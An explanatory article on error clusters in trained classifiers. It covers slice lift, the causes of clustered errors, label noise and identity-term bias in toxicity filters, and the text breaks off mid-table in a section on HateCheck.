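# Searching for error clusters in trained classifiers

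## What is an error cluster?

An error cluster is a group of similar inputs on which a trained classifier makes mistakes far more often than it does overall, and for a shared reason. A classifier is a model trained to assign each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email, "collapsed lung" or "no collapsed lung" for a chest x-ray, or "toxic" or "not toxic" for an online comment. Mistakes are often concentrated among similar inputs, so one wrong answer may indicate that the classifier gets many similar inputs wrong too.

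### How a classifier decides, and how people measure it

Developers train a classifier instead of writing its rule by hand. They collect examples, attach the correct label to each, and run an algorithm that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The trained model then gives every new input a score, usually between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns the score into a label. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* illustrates this with two emails that a spam filter scores at 0.99 and 0.51. A threshold of 0.5 sends both to the spam folder, while a threshold of 0.95 sends only the first.

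A filter of this kind can produce false positives, which are harmless inputs that it flags as harmful, and false negatives, which are harmful inputs that it passes as harmless. Raising the threshold generally reduces false positives and increases false negatives. As long as some harmless inputs score higher than some harmful ones, no threshold eliminates both, and the right setting depends on which mistake is worse.

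Much of the evidence about error clusters comes from filters that score comments for toxicity. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, offers a widely studied one called Perspective, but has announced on the Perspective API website that the service will end after December 31, 2026. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it will probably drive someone out of the discussion. *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities* (Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020) reports Perspective's scores for some short, harmless sentences. "I am a person" scored 0.08 and "I am a tall person" 0.03, but "I am a deaf person" scored 0.44 and "I am a person with mental illness" 0.62. Whether these scores are errors depends on the threshold. A site that flags everything above 0.5 would flag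 only the sentence about mental illness; at 0.4 it would also flag the one about deafness.

Developers judge a classifier on a held-out test set, labelled examples that they kept out of training. *Datasets*, a course page, explains that success on different examples is stronger proof of a model's fitness than success on its training examples, which it might have memorised. Developers usually summarise the test result as accuracy, the share of test examples that the classifier labels correctly. The error rate is the share it labels incorrectly.

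### Average accuracy and slice accuracy

Suppose a comment filter labels 10,000 test comments and gets 500 wrong. Two hundred of the 10,000 comments mention deafness, and the filter gets 80 of those wrong. The same comparison can be made for any classifier.

| Comments | Number | Errors | Error rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention deafness | 200 | 80 | 40% | 60% |
| All others | 9,800 | 420 | 4.3% | 95.7% |
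| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 5% | 95% |

The comments that mention deafness form a slice, which is any subset of inputs defined by a shared property. A slice need not have a high error rate. Comments posted on a Tuesday are also a slice, and the filter probably does no worse on them than on other comments.

Lift is the error rate within a slice divided by the overall error rate, here 40% / 5% = 8. There is a second way to reach the same number. Microsoft's *Assess errors in machine learning models*, the documentation for a debugging dashboard, uses the term "error coverage" for the portion of all errors that fall into a subgroup. The deafness slice holds 2% of the comments and 80 of the 500 errors, so its error coverage is 16%, and 16% / 2% is again 8. The two calculations always agree, by Bayes' rule:

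P(error | slice) / P(error) = P(slice | error) / P(slice)

The right-hand side corresponds to what a person notices when reading through many mistakes. About sixteen in a hundred randomly picked mistakes would mention deafness, compared with about two in a hundred randomly picked comments.

None of this is visible in the overall accuracy of 95%, which is an average of the slice accuracies, weighted by size: 0.02 × 60% + 0.98 × 95.7% = 95%. A filter that spread its 500 mistakes evenly, with ten of them on comments about deafness, would have the same accuracy. If the filter mislabelled all 200 of those comments and did as well as before on the others, its accuracy would still be 93.8%.

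A held-out test set offers no protection here, because it usually has the same mix of large and small slices as the training data. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) showed this with a model built on a public collection of 112,120 chest x-rays. The model detected collapsed lungs with an overall AUC of 0.87. AUC is the probability that the model scores a random x-ray with the condition above a random one without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). A radiologist who looked through the mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors use to treat a collapsed lung. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Four in five of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the overall figure hid the model's poor performance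 on untreated patients, for whom the condition can be fatal.

### When a slice is a cluster

Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, state the condition as an inequality. They write it for images, but it carries over to any input x:

E[failure on x, for x drawn from the slice] ≫ E[failure on x, for x drawn from all inputs]

In words, the expected failure rate within the slice is much higher than the overall failure rate. The expected rate covers every input with the slice's defining property, including inputs that nobody has tested yet. If it covered only tested inputs, the condition would rule out very little. Any single error would be a slice of one with an error rate of 100% and, in the example above, a lift of 20. An auditor could also group 80 unrelated mistakes and call them a cluster.

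There is no fixed threshold for how much higher a slice's error rate must be. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *DOMINO*, leave the margin to the application and set it at ten percentage points of accuracy for the models they trained. The deafness slice exceeds that margin, with a gap of about 36 points. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues also compare the slice with the inputs outside it, whereas Gao and colleagues compare it with all inputs. The choice hardly matters for a small slice (in the example, the error rate is 4.3% outside the slice and 5% overall), but it would matter for a slice that makes up half the data. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026), which concerns medical images, uses a stricter comparison between inputs with and without an attribute that share the same true label. This avoids flagging a slice only because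 it contains more inputs with a label on which the classifier is weak everywhere.

Lift cannot exceed one divided by the overall error rate, because a slice's error rate cannot exceed 100%. The maximum lift is 20 for a filter that errs on 5% of inputs, but only 3.3 for one that errs on 30%. When a classifier is poor overall, a slice with modest lift can therefore still have a very high error rate, so it is safer to look at the slice's error rate as well.

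### A single failure and a failure mode

An error cluster must have a high error rate, and its errors must have a reason in common. Counting the errors cannot show whether they share a reason.

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a failure case, which is a single input that a model gets wrong, from a failure mode, which is a recurring pattern of failures with a common mechanism or cause. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of going from a case to a mode. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, whether London or Montreal is further north. With two possible one-word answers, the model is in effect a classifier. It wrongly answered Montreal. That answer is a seed error, the first known error, from which a search for similar ones starts. Zhang and colleagues wondered whether the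 model tends to treat colder places as more northern, so they asked whether someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go north or south. GPT-5 answered south, although Paris is slightly further north than the much colder Ulaanbaatar.

A slice containing this pair of errors can be defined by what the input is about, as "questions about which of two cities is further north", or by how the model fails, as "questions in which the colder city is the more southern one". If the guess about cold places is right, the first slice will have a lower error rate, because it includes pairs such as Oslo and Rome, where the colder city is further north and a faulty rule produces the correct answer. The second slice excludes those pairs and should consist largely of errors. Two wrong answers are weak evidence for the guess, but they are enough to choose the next question.

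Errors on one topic can also have several causes. In the deafness example, the filter might flag harmless remarks because the word "deaf" raises the filter's score, and also pass mockery of deaf people because it contains no swear words. Repairing one of these failure modes could easily make the other worse. A partial check is whether the errors in a slice have the same wrong label. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a coherence score, 1 − H(p) / log L, where L is the number of labels, p is the distribution of wrong labels within the slice and H is its entropy, a measure of how mixed that distribution is. If all 80 errors on comments about deafness are false positives, the score is 1. If 40 are false positives and 40 false negatives, it is 0. The paper uses the score to rank slices because some of the slices that an algorithm returns are noise.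 Errors with the same wrong label may still have different causes, since two unrelated faults can both push harmless comments over the threshold.

A description of the topic can miss the cause of the errors entirely. Gao and colleagues cite the caption "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom", which an automatic method produced for a group of misclassified images. The caption makes sense, but the classifier failed on only 10% of new images that matched it.

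### Embeddings and similarity

To search for inputs that resemble a seed error, a computer needs a measure of similarity. Most searches use embeddings. An embedding represents an input as a list of numbers, so that similar inputs lie close together. Counting shared words works poorly because inputs with similar meanings, such as "I am deaf" and "my hearing is gone", may have no words in common.

Google's *Embeddings* explains the idea with food. It gives each dish one number for how much it resembles a sandwich and another for how much it resembles a dessert. A hot dog might get (0.2, −0.5) and an apple strudel (0.5, 0.3). They are only 0.3 apart on the sandwich scale alone. With both numbers, the distance is √(0.3² + 0.8²), or about 0.85, which better fits the common view that they are quite different. Real embeddings often have several hundred numbers, and people can rarely say what any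 one of them stands for.

Closeness can represent similarity because of how a model learns these numbers. One common training task is to predict the words around a given word. People ride both horses and burros down into canyons, so the words around "horse" and "burro" are much the same. The model therefore learns similar numbers for the two, even if nobody has labeled both as animals. Developers can also embed whole sentences, images and sound.

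What counts as close depends on the task, however. In Google's example, cereal and breakfast sausage would be close in a model that suggests dishes by time of day, but far apart in one that separates vegetarian food from the rest. Huang and colleagues point out that embeddings of the input alone tend to group errors by topic, which mixes different failure mechanisms. They therefore have a language model write a short description of what went wrong, and embed it with the input as one text. Without a description, the question about moving to Paris might be placed among questions about travel. Adding "took the colder city for the more northern one" should move it closer to the question about London and Montreal.

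### Who looks for clusters

Developers have the easiest access, since they have the model, the training data and a labelled test set. They search to repair the classifier or to decide where it is safe to use. For example, Gao and colleagues mention vision models for self-driving cars, which fail in unusual weather. A developer who knows this can collect more images of such weather to repair the model, or restrict when the car drives itself.

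Outside auditors often see only a classifier's inputs and outputs. Their work matters most when someone else must decide whether to trust the classifier. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues warn that a regulator could approve a medical model based on its overall performance even though it performs far worse on the patients at greatest risk.

People whose harmless comments a filter flags may be the most affected by its errors, but they have the least information about them. Hutchinson and colleagues describe how high scores for mentions of disability could cause harm. Disabled people are more likely than others to write about disability, so the false positives would fall disproportionately on them. A site might remove their comments. If moderators review comments in order of score, some writers would wait longer than others for approval, and readers would come across the subject less often. Each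 writer sees only the decision on their own comment, so they can't tell whether a removal was an isolated mistake or part of a cluster of eighty. Zhang and colleagues note that reports of errors can arrive from scattered places and that sorting them into meaningful groups takes a lot of work.

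## Why does one error make similar errors likely?

If a classifier fails far more often on some kinds of input than on others, a randomly found error probably comes from a kind on which it fails often. The classifier is therefore more likely than average to fail on the next input of that kind too. The first error is evidence of a high error rate, not a cause of later errors.

### The chance of a second error

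Suppose that the comments a filter sees divide into many topics of equal size, and that each topic has its own error rate p. An auditor picks a comment at random, sees the filter get it wrong, and then picks another comment on the same topic. If errors within a topic are independent of one another, both comments fail with probability p². Over all topics this averages E[p²], while the first comment alone fails with probability E[p]. Dividing the two gives the chance of a second error after a first:

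P(second error | first error) = E[p²] / E[p] = E[p] + Var(p) / E[p]

The last step uses the definition of variance, Var(p) = E[p²] − E[p]². The variance measures how much error rates differ between topics, and it accounts for the whole rise above the average rate E[p].

For example, let 95% of topics have an error rate of 2% and let the other 5% have an error rate of 60%. Then:

E[p] = 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.049

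E[p²] = 0.95 × 0.02² + 0.05 × 0.60² = 0.01838

E[p²] / E[p] = 0.01838 / 0.049 ≈ 0.375

The filter misclassifies 4.9% of comments overall, but after one error it has about a 37.5% chance of misclassifying the next comment on the same topic. Bayes' rule gives the same probability and can also be applied to other findings.

| Comments tested on the topic so far | Chance that the topic is a bad one | Chance that the next comment fails |
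|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 4.9% |
| One correct | 2% | 3.2% |
| One error | 61% | 37.5% |
| One error, one correct | 39% | 25% |
| Two errors | 98% | 59% |

An error is much more informative than a correct answer because errors are rare in most topics. Even after one error and one correct answer in a topic, the next comment from it is five times as likely as an average comment to be misclassified, so a single correct answer is a poor reason to stop suspecting the topic.

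If every topic had an error rate of 4.9%, the variance would be zero and the classifier would have a 4.9% chance of misclassifying the next comment, however many errors the auditor had already seen.

The result also depends on how the auditor sorts comments into topics. In this example, one topic in twenty is bad. If the auditor grouped each bad topic with nineteen good ones, every group would have an error rate of 4.9%, and finding an error in one group would again not help predict where other errors are, even though the filter made the same mistakes. A seed error is therefore useful only if the auditor can guess which of its properties the other errors share. A misjudged comment about a deaf footballer might belong to a cluster about deafness, to one about football, or to none.

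The formula averages over all possible first errors, including isolated ones in topics the classifier handles well. The filter from the earlier example errs on 40% of comments about deafness and 4.3% of the rest. With only these two groups, E[p²] / E[p] is just 10%, because most of the filter's mistakes are on comments that aren't about deafness. If an auditor's first error is on a comment about deafness, the expected error rate on other comments about deafness is 40%.

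### What makes error rates differ

Researchers can study the causes by creating them on purpose. *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) tests a method for finding slices on 1,235 models from a collection by Eyuboglu and colleagues. To make the models produce particular errors, Eyuboglu and colleagues had made some examples rare in the training data, tied an irrelevant feature to a label, or given some examples wrong labels. All three problems also occur by accident, and a fourth cause requires no fault in the training data.

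A classifier learns to link an irrelevant feature to a label when the two occur together in the training examples, because the training algorithm fits whatever tells the examples apart. Wang and colleagues showed this with a model that estimates age groups from bone x-rays. They added a tag, a stripe or a blur to every training image from one age group, mid-puberty, and left the test images unchanged. For each of the three marks, the worst slice they found consisted of mid-puberty test images, which lacked the mark. They then estimated which training images, if removed, would most reduce the model's loss on that slice. About 80% of those images had the planted mark.

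The same thing seems to happen with text. Wang and colleagues also examined a model that sorts news stories into four subjects and gets 475 of 7,600 test stories wrong. One slice held 45 business stories, on topics such as a British supermarket's sales and a Nigerian claim against Shell, and the model classified them all as world news. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model may treat any story that names a country as world news, although they did not test this. Nine slices contained about 92% of the model's errors, and the model classified only 3% of the 452 stories in them correctly.

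The method partly creates this concentration of errors. It groups stories by their correct and predicted labels as well as by content, so business stories that mention a country and that the model classified correctly would tend to fall into other groups. Zero accuracy in such a slice therefore does not mean that the model will misclassify the next business story about Nigeria.

A classifier that relies on particular words can make both false positives and false negatives. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a toxicity classifier that made 118 false positives and 120 false negatives on 4,000 online comments. The false positives were political or emotional comments with strong wording, and the false negatives were comments whose toxicity was indirect or depended on context. Only 316 of the comments were toxic, so despite the similar totals, the classifier missed 38% of the toxic comments and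 flagged 3% of the harmless ones.

Missing inputs are a second cause. Where the training data has no examples, nothing corrects the classifier's guesses, and they may all be wrong in the same way. Wang and colleagues give the example of a hip fracture detector trained at one hospital and used at another, whose patients include groups absent from the first. Missing inputs can also tie a word to a label. Google gives this explanation for why Jigsaw's Perspective filter wrongly flagged some comments as toxic when they contained identity terms, which are words that name a social group, such as "gay" or "Muslim". Jigsaw had checked the labels in its training data and found them accurate. A second audit of the data showed that most comments with terms for race, religion and gender really were toxic. The data had too few harmless comments with the same terms.

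Annotators can also cause a cluster by repeatedly mislabelling one kind of input. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) is an audit of a large collection of scanned documents, sorted by type. About 10.5% of the labels were faulty overall, but the figure was 31% for letters, largely because of confusion between letters and memos. A classifier trained on these labels could easily learn the confusion. Similarly, annotators for a toxicity filter might mistake a dialect for rudeness. A held-out test set won't reveal such a cluster if its labels came from the same annotators, because a classifier that repeats their mistakes will be scored as correct.

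The fourth cause is a difference between the category the classifier learned and the one the tester has in mind. Suppose developers train a filter to catch anything offensive, but a tester counts only hatred of a social group as harmful. The tester will then count every flagged post that is merely offensive as a false positive, although the filter does what its developers wanted. *Exploring ChatGPT for Toxicity Detection in GitHub* (2023) may contain an example. ChatGPT classified GitHub comments, flagging 100 that annotators had labelled harmless and missing only 6 that they had labelled toxic, which is what one would expect if it applied a broader definition of toxicity than they did.

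Gomez, Machado and colleagues report a more general sign of the problem in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024). A model trained on ToxiGen, a set of statements about social groups, scored 83% on ToxiGen's test examples but 58% to 68% on three other collections of harmful and harmless text. Different notions of harm probably explain only part of the drop, since people wrote one of the three specifically to challenge classifiers.

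### A causal test with identity terms

Most of these explanations infer a cause from the errors. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) also changed the suspected cause and measured how the errors changed. They worked at Jigsaw, whose early toxicity models gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". They trained on 127,820 comments, each labelled toxic or non-toxic, from Wikipedia talk pages, where editors discuss articles.

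They compared how often identity terms appeared in toxic comments and in all comments. "Gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall. In their general test set, a sample of the same kind of comments, 9.6% were toxic. If the training data had the same share, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a comment with the word is toxic:

P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) × P(toxic) / P("gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 58%

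The same calculation for other terms gives very different results.

| Term | Share of toxic comments with the term | Share of all comments with the term | Chance that a comment with the term is toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 24% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 3% |

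A crude classifier that checks only for the word "gay" and uses a threshold of 0.5 would flag every comment containing the word, because 58% of them are toxic. It would therefore misclassify all the harmless ones. Yet flagging them all minimises errors on the training data for a classifier with no other information. The same rule applied to "black" would pass every comment containing that word.

These percentages illustrate the mechanism, but they do not describe the study's classifier, a neural network that can also use the surrounding words. Dixon and colleagues argue that the network had the capacity to learn from context but too few harmless examples to do so. Word counts can also be a poor guide to the network's errors. Comments containing "bisexual" were toxic less often than average, although this estimate rests on very few comments. Yet the word comes second, after "queer", in the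 study's chart of false positive rates, which appears to run from the worst term to the best. The network may have treated "bisexual" like the words that occur in similar contexts.

The figures also differ from Google's account, in which most comments with identity terms were toxic. Dixon and colleagues list frequencies for 13 terms, and only "gay" appears mostly in toxic comments. But a term can raise a comment's score if comments containing it are toxic more often than others, even if most of them are not toxic. A few points can then push a borderline comment over the threshold.

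Dixon and colleagues intervened by adding passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the most affected terms to the training data. They assumed that published articles are not toxic, and a check of 1,000 passages found that 99.5% were not. For each term, they added enough passages to lower the toxic share of examples containing it to that of the whole dataset. "Gay" alone would need about 3,200. They also balanced the passages by length, because short comments were more often toxic and the network was sensitive to length. In total, they added 4,620 passages, which increased the training data by less than 4%.

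They trained one version of the network on the original data, a second with these passages added, and a third, as a control, with 4,620 random passages from Wikipedia articles. They trained each version ten times because results vary between runs.

The general test set of 31,866 comments could show whether the repair made the network worse on other comments. To measure errors on identity terms, the researchers built a second test set of 77,000 sentences by filling the blanks in template sentences with different terms. One harmless template was "I am a ___ person, ask me anything", and one toxic template was "I hate all ___". Half of the sentences were toxic. Every term went into the same templates, so a difference in error rates between two terms must come from the terms themselves.

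Their main measure of unevenness adds up, over all terms t, how far each term's false positive rate lies from the overall rate:

False positive equality difference = Σₜ |FPR − FPRₜ|

False negatives have a matching sum. Both sums require a threshold, and Dixon and colleagues chose the one at which the two error rates are equal on the general test set.

A third measure, pinned AUC, needs no threshold. For each term, it is the AUC on a mixture of sentences containing the term and an equal number drawn from the whole set. The mixture is needed because a classifier can rank the sentences about one group perfectly while scoring them all too high. Its AUC on that group alone would be 1, but in the mixture some harmless sentences about the group would outrank toxic sentences about others. *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) later showed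 that the measure can mislead when some terms have a larger share of toxic examples than others. The templates avoid this problem because they give every term the same share.

| Measure | Original data | Passages with identity terms added | Random passages added |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, general test set | 0.960 | 0.959 | 0.957 |
| AUC, templates | 0.952 | 0.960 | 0.946 |
| Equality difference for false positives | 74.13 | 52.94 | 77.72 |
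| Equality difference for false negatives | 36.73 | 30.73 | 36.91 |
| Equality difference for pinned AUC | 6.37 | 4.07 | 6.84 |

The sum for a single network cannot exceed 51, the number of terms, so the published sums apparently add up all ten training runs. If so, a term's false positive rate originally differed from the overall rate by an average of 14.5 percentage points. This difference stayed at about 15 points with the random passages and fell to 10.4 with the passages containing identity terms.

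Adding a few thousand encyclopaedia passages to the training data corrected many false positives at once, which should not have happened if each had its own cause. The passages came from articles rather than comments, and they shared the identity terms with the test sentences. The control rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that any extra text from Wikipedia would have helped. The errors must therefore have depended, at least in part, on how often each term appeared in toxic and harmless training examples. This is a shared cause in the sense that matters to an auditor, because a single change reduced errors that one fault had produced in many different sentences.

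The balancing by length may explain some of the difference, as the study describes no such balancing for the random passages. The equality differences also measure how even the error rates are rather than how low, so a network that wrongly flagged every group equally often would get a perfect score. This is less of a worry here because the repaired network had a higher AUC on the templates, meaning that it separated toxic from harmless sentences better than before. More than two thirds of the unevenness in false positives remained, some of which may come from other causes or from associations that the extra passages weakened but didn't remove.

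### Errors that do not cluster

Many apparent errors have no shared cause, and they make the real clusters harder to see. In the example with 4.9% errors overall, suppose the test labels are wrong for a random 5% of comments. One apparent error would then raise the chance of another on the same topic to about 23%, instead of 37.5%.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong, on average, in ten widely used test sets. Wrong labels make up a much larger share of a good classifier's apparent errors, because its predictions differ from most of the wrong labels and few of the right ones. If 3.3% of labels are wrong at random and a two-label classifier truly errs on 5% of inputs, about 39% of its apparent errors will be correct predictions with wrong labels.

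Measurements on real classifiers broadly agree with this. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, checked the old labels of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, against a new set of human labels. He found that 11.1% of the old labels were wrong overall, and that 28% were wrong among the images that one common classifier had misjudged. The shares tend to be higher for text. Of ChatGPT's 106 apparent errors on GitHub comments, 46 were labelling errors. *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (2023), which covers models that mark the toxic words in a text, reports doubtful labels for 23.5% of the sampled errors on one dataset and 40.9% on another, HateXplain.

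HateXplain is a collection of 20,148 social media posts that annotators labeled as hate speech, offensive or normal. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) found questionable labels on 335 of the roughly 600 test posts that their model got wrong. Without those 335 posts, the model's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 81.4%. The higher figure probably overstates its accuracy, because they looked for bad labels among the model's mistakes, and removing mistakes is bound to raise accuracy. They also acknowledge that some of the cases may be legitimate disagreements.

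Wrong labels can cluster, as the mislabelled letters in RVL-CDIP show. In *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025), a review of tweets labelled by the writer's stance found wrong labels on 29% of those about atheism and 44% of those about feminism. Wang and colleagues' news model produced a slice of 139 stories that it mostly classified as business but that were mostly labelled science and technology in the test set. One of them reported Intel's higher profits, so the model may well have been right. Such a slice is a real group of similar disagreements, but retraining the classifier would be the wrong response.

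Borderline cases, where competent people disagree about the right answer, are hard to separate from wrong labels in practice. For *Digital Guardians* (2025), a study of hate speech in German newspaper comments, four experienced annotators relabelled 91 test comments. Each disagreed with between 16 and 26 of the original labels, but all four agreed that the original was wrong in only five cases.

Disagreement among annotators accounts for a large share of errors on HateXplain. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) trained a classifier on the majority label of three annotators. It correctly classified about 80% of the posts on which the annotators agreed and 58% of those on which they disagreed. The disputed posts made up half of the test set, so by calculation they contained about two thirds of the errors.

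Even so, disputed posts are a poor target for a search. Their error rate was 42%, less than 1.4 times the overall rate of 31%. If we apply E[p²] / E[p] to the disputed and undisputed posts, one error raises the chance of another in the same group only from 31% to 35%. Many disputed posts also lack a correct answer that a repaired classifier could give. When two annotators disagreed about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive, they had usually highlighted much the same words as evidence. They seem to have read the post in the same way but applied different thresholds for calling it hateful.

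The last source of isolated errors is chance in training. Training starts from partly random numbers and uses the examples in a random order, so two runs on the same data produce slightly different classifiers. Gomez and colleagues trained a toxicity model 40 times, changing only the random seed that controls these choices, and kept the 35 versions that performed about as well as an existing model. The 35 versions did not all agree on 34% of the test texts. That figure overstates the problem for any one classifier, because it includes texts where only one version differs from the rest. On average, two versions disagreed on 8.3% of the texts.

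The pairwise figure allows a rough estimate of how many errors are due to chance in a single training run. When two versions disagree about whether a text is toxic, one of them must be wrong, so each is wrong on about half of the disputed texts, or 4% of all texts. The existing model erred on 17% to 42% of texts, depending on the test set. If the retrained versions did about as well, a typical second run would replace between a tenth and a fifth of one version's errors with different ones. Across the four test sets, versions of the model contradicted each other more often on statements about LGBTQ people than on statements about women or men.

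Adding up the shares for wrong labels, borderline cases and chance in training would overstate the total, because the three overlap. A disputed post is more likely than others to have a questionable label, and Gomez and colleagues found that their models' predictions also differed more often on texts the annotators had disagreed about.

A developer can detect errors due to chance by retraining the classifier with a few different seeds and seeing which errors disappear. An outside auditor with access to only one version has to test more inputs of the same kind instead. But an error can persist across models without being a real failure. In one of Guo's comparisons, 61% of the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong were mislabeled.

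## Do text classifiers' errors cluster around identity terms?

Text classifiers' errors often cluster around identity terms, but the typical error has changed. Toxicity filters of the late 2010s gave high scores to harmless texts that mentioned gay people and several other groups. Four language models tested in 2026 showed little of this pattern on matched sentences, but two of them missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups.

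### Measuring a gap without a threshold

A comparison of error rates depends on the threshold. A filter may treat two groups alike at a threshold of 0.9 and very differently at 0.5, and the sites that use it choose their own thresholds. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, proposed measures that need no threshold. They sort labelled texts into four sets: harmless and harmful texts that mention a group, and harmless and harmful texts from the rest of the data, which they call the background. Three of their measures are AUCs, which differ in the sets that the harmful and the harmless texts come from:

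- Subgroup AUC compares harmful and harmless texts that both mention the group. A low value means that the classifier can't tell them apart.
- BPSN AUC ("background positive, subgroup negative") compares harmful texts from the background with harmless texts about the group. A low value warns of false positives.
- BNSP AUC ("background negative, subgroup positive") compares harmful texts about the group with harmless texts from the background. A low value warns of false negatives.

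For example, suppose a filter scores three harmless and three harmful comments from the background, and as many about each of three groups.

| Comments | Scores of harmless comments | Scores of harmful comments | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 | | | |
| Group A | 0.40, 0.65, 0.75 | 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
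| Group B | 0.02, 0.05, 0.08 | 0.15, 0.25, 0.55 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Group C | 0.20, 0.40, 0.55 | 0.35, 0.52, 0.90 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |

Three harmful background comments and three harmless comments about group A make nine pairs. The harmful comment scores higher in six of them, so the BPSN AUC is 6/9, or 0.67.

With a threshold of 0.5, the filter makes no mistakes on the background. It flags two of the three harmless comments about group A, misses two of the three harmful comments about group B, and makes one mistake of each kind on group C. The filter ranks the comments about A perfectly but scores them all too high. A threshold of 0.8 for that group alone would remove its errors, but no threshold would remove both errors on C.

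These measures, unlike pinned AUC, do not depend on how many of a group's texts are harmful, which matters for real comments. Borkan and colleagues collected 1.8 million comments from online forums and had people label their toxicity and, for 450,000 of them, the groups they referred to. About 28% of the comments about gay or lesbian people were toxic, compared with 8% of all comments.

An AUC of 1 can still hide a shift in scores that is too small to put any harmful text below a harmless one. To detect this, Borkan and colleagues also compare harmless texts with harmless texts, and harmful with harmful. Leaving ties aside, their average equality gap is:

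Average equality gap = P(text about the group scores above background text) − 1/2

The gap is 0 if a text about the group is as likely to score above a background text as below it, and it reaches 0.5 if every text about the group outscores every background text.

They applied all these measures to two versions of Perspective, using short template sentences. Jigsaw had trained the second version with additional harmless texts containing identity terms, the fix that Dixon and colleagues had tested.

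| Term | BPSN AUC, first version | BPSN AUC, later version | Gap for harmless texts, first version | Gap for harmless texts, later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| straight | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.26 | −0.17 |

A BPSN AUC of 0.43 means that a harmless sentence with the word "homosexual" scored higher than a toxic sentence without it more often than not. The subgroup AUC for the same word was 0.98, so Perspective could tell toxic from harmless sentences when both contained the word. Its errors were like those on group A in the example.

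The repair raised the BPSN AUCs considerably but hardly changed the gaps for harmless texts. In the later version, a harmless sentence with "gay" still scored higher than a harmless sentence without it 97% of the time. This might have no visible effect on a site with a high threshold, but where moderators review comments in order of score, harmless comments containing "gay" would still be near the front of the queue.

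Differences between groups were wider in the real comments than in the templates, and broadly the same groups were worst affected. The repair helped mainly with comments under 100 characters, where Jigsaw had added most of the new training text. Across all lengths, the two versions differed little. Testing only on short templates would therefore have made the repair look more complete than it was.

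Researchers still use the three AUCs. *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026), which presents a hate speech classifier, averages each one over all groups. An average makes it easier to compare two classifiers, but an auditor looking for a cluster needs the separate figure for each group.

### HateCheck and the classifiers of 2020

Real comments about different groups also differ in length, tone and topic, so a gap in error rates between groups may not come from the identity terms. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, a test that removes most of these differences. Its 3,728 short English texts are each either clearly hateful or clearly not. They define hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group, or a person for belonging to one.

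The test covers 29 kinds of text, called functions. Eighteen are forms of hate, such as threats, dehumanising statements and hate with deliberate misspellings. The other eleven resemble hate but are not hateful. For instance, "I love immigrants" differs by one word from a hateful test case. Röttger and colleagues chose the functions from earlier research and from interviews with 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate.

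Röttger and colleagues made most of the texts from templates, with terms for seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five annotators then checked each text. For 22 of the original 3,901 texts, fewer than four of the five agreed with the intended label, so the researchers removed these and every other text from the same templates.

The researchers tested four classifiers in late 2020 and early 2021. Two were versions of BERT, a language model that developers can train further for a particular task, each trained on a different set of labelled tweets. The other two were commercial products, Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. For Perspective, the researchers used its score for attacks on identity. The tests used the same 421 template sentences for each identity group.

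| Group | BERT, first collection | BERT, second collection | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 34.9% | 52.3% | 80.5% | 23.0% |
| Trans people | 69.1% | 69.4% | 80.8% | 26.4% |
| Gay people | 73.9% | 74.3% | 80.8% | 25.9% |
| Black people | 69.8% | 72.2% | 80.5% | 26.6% |
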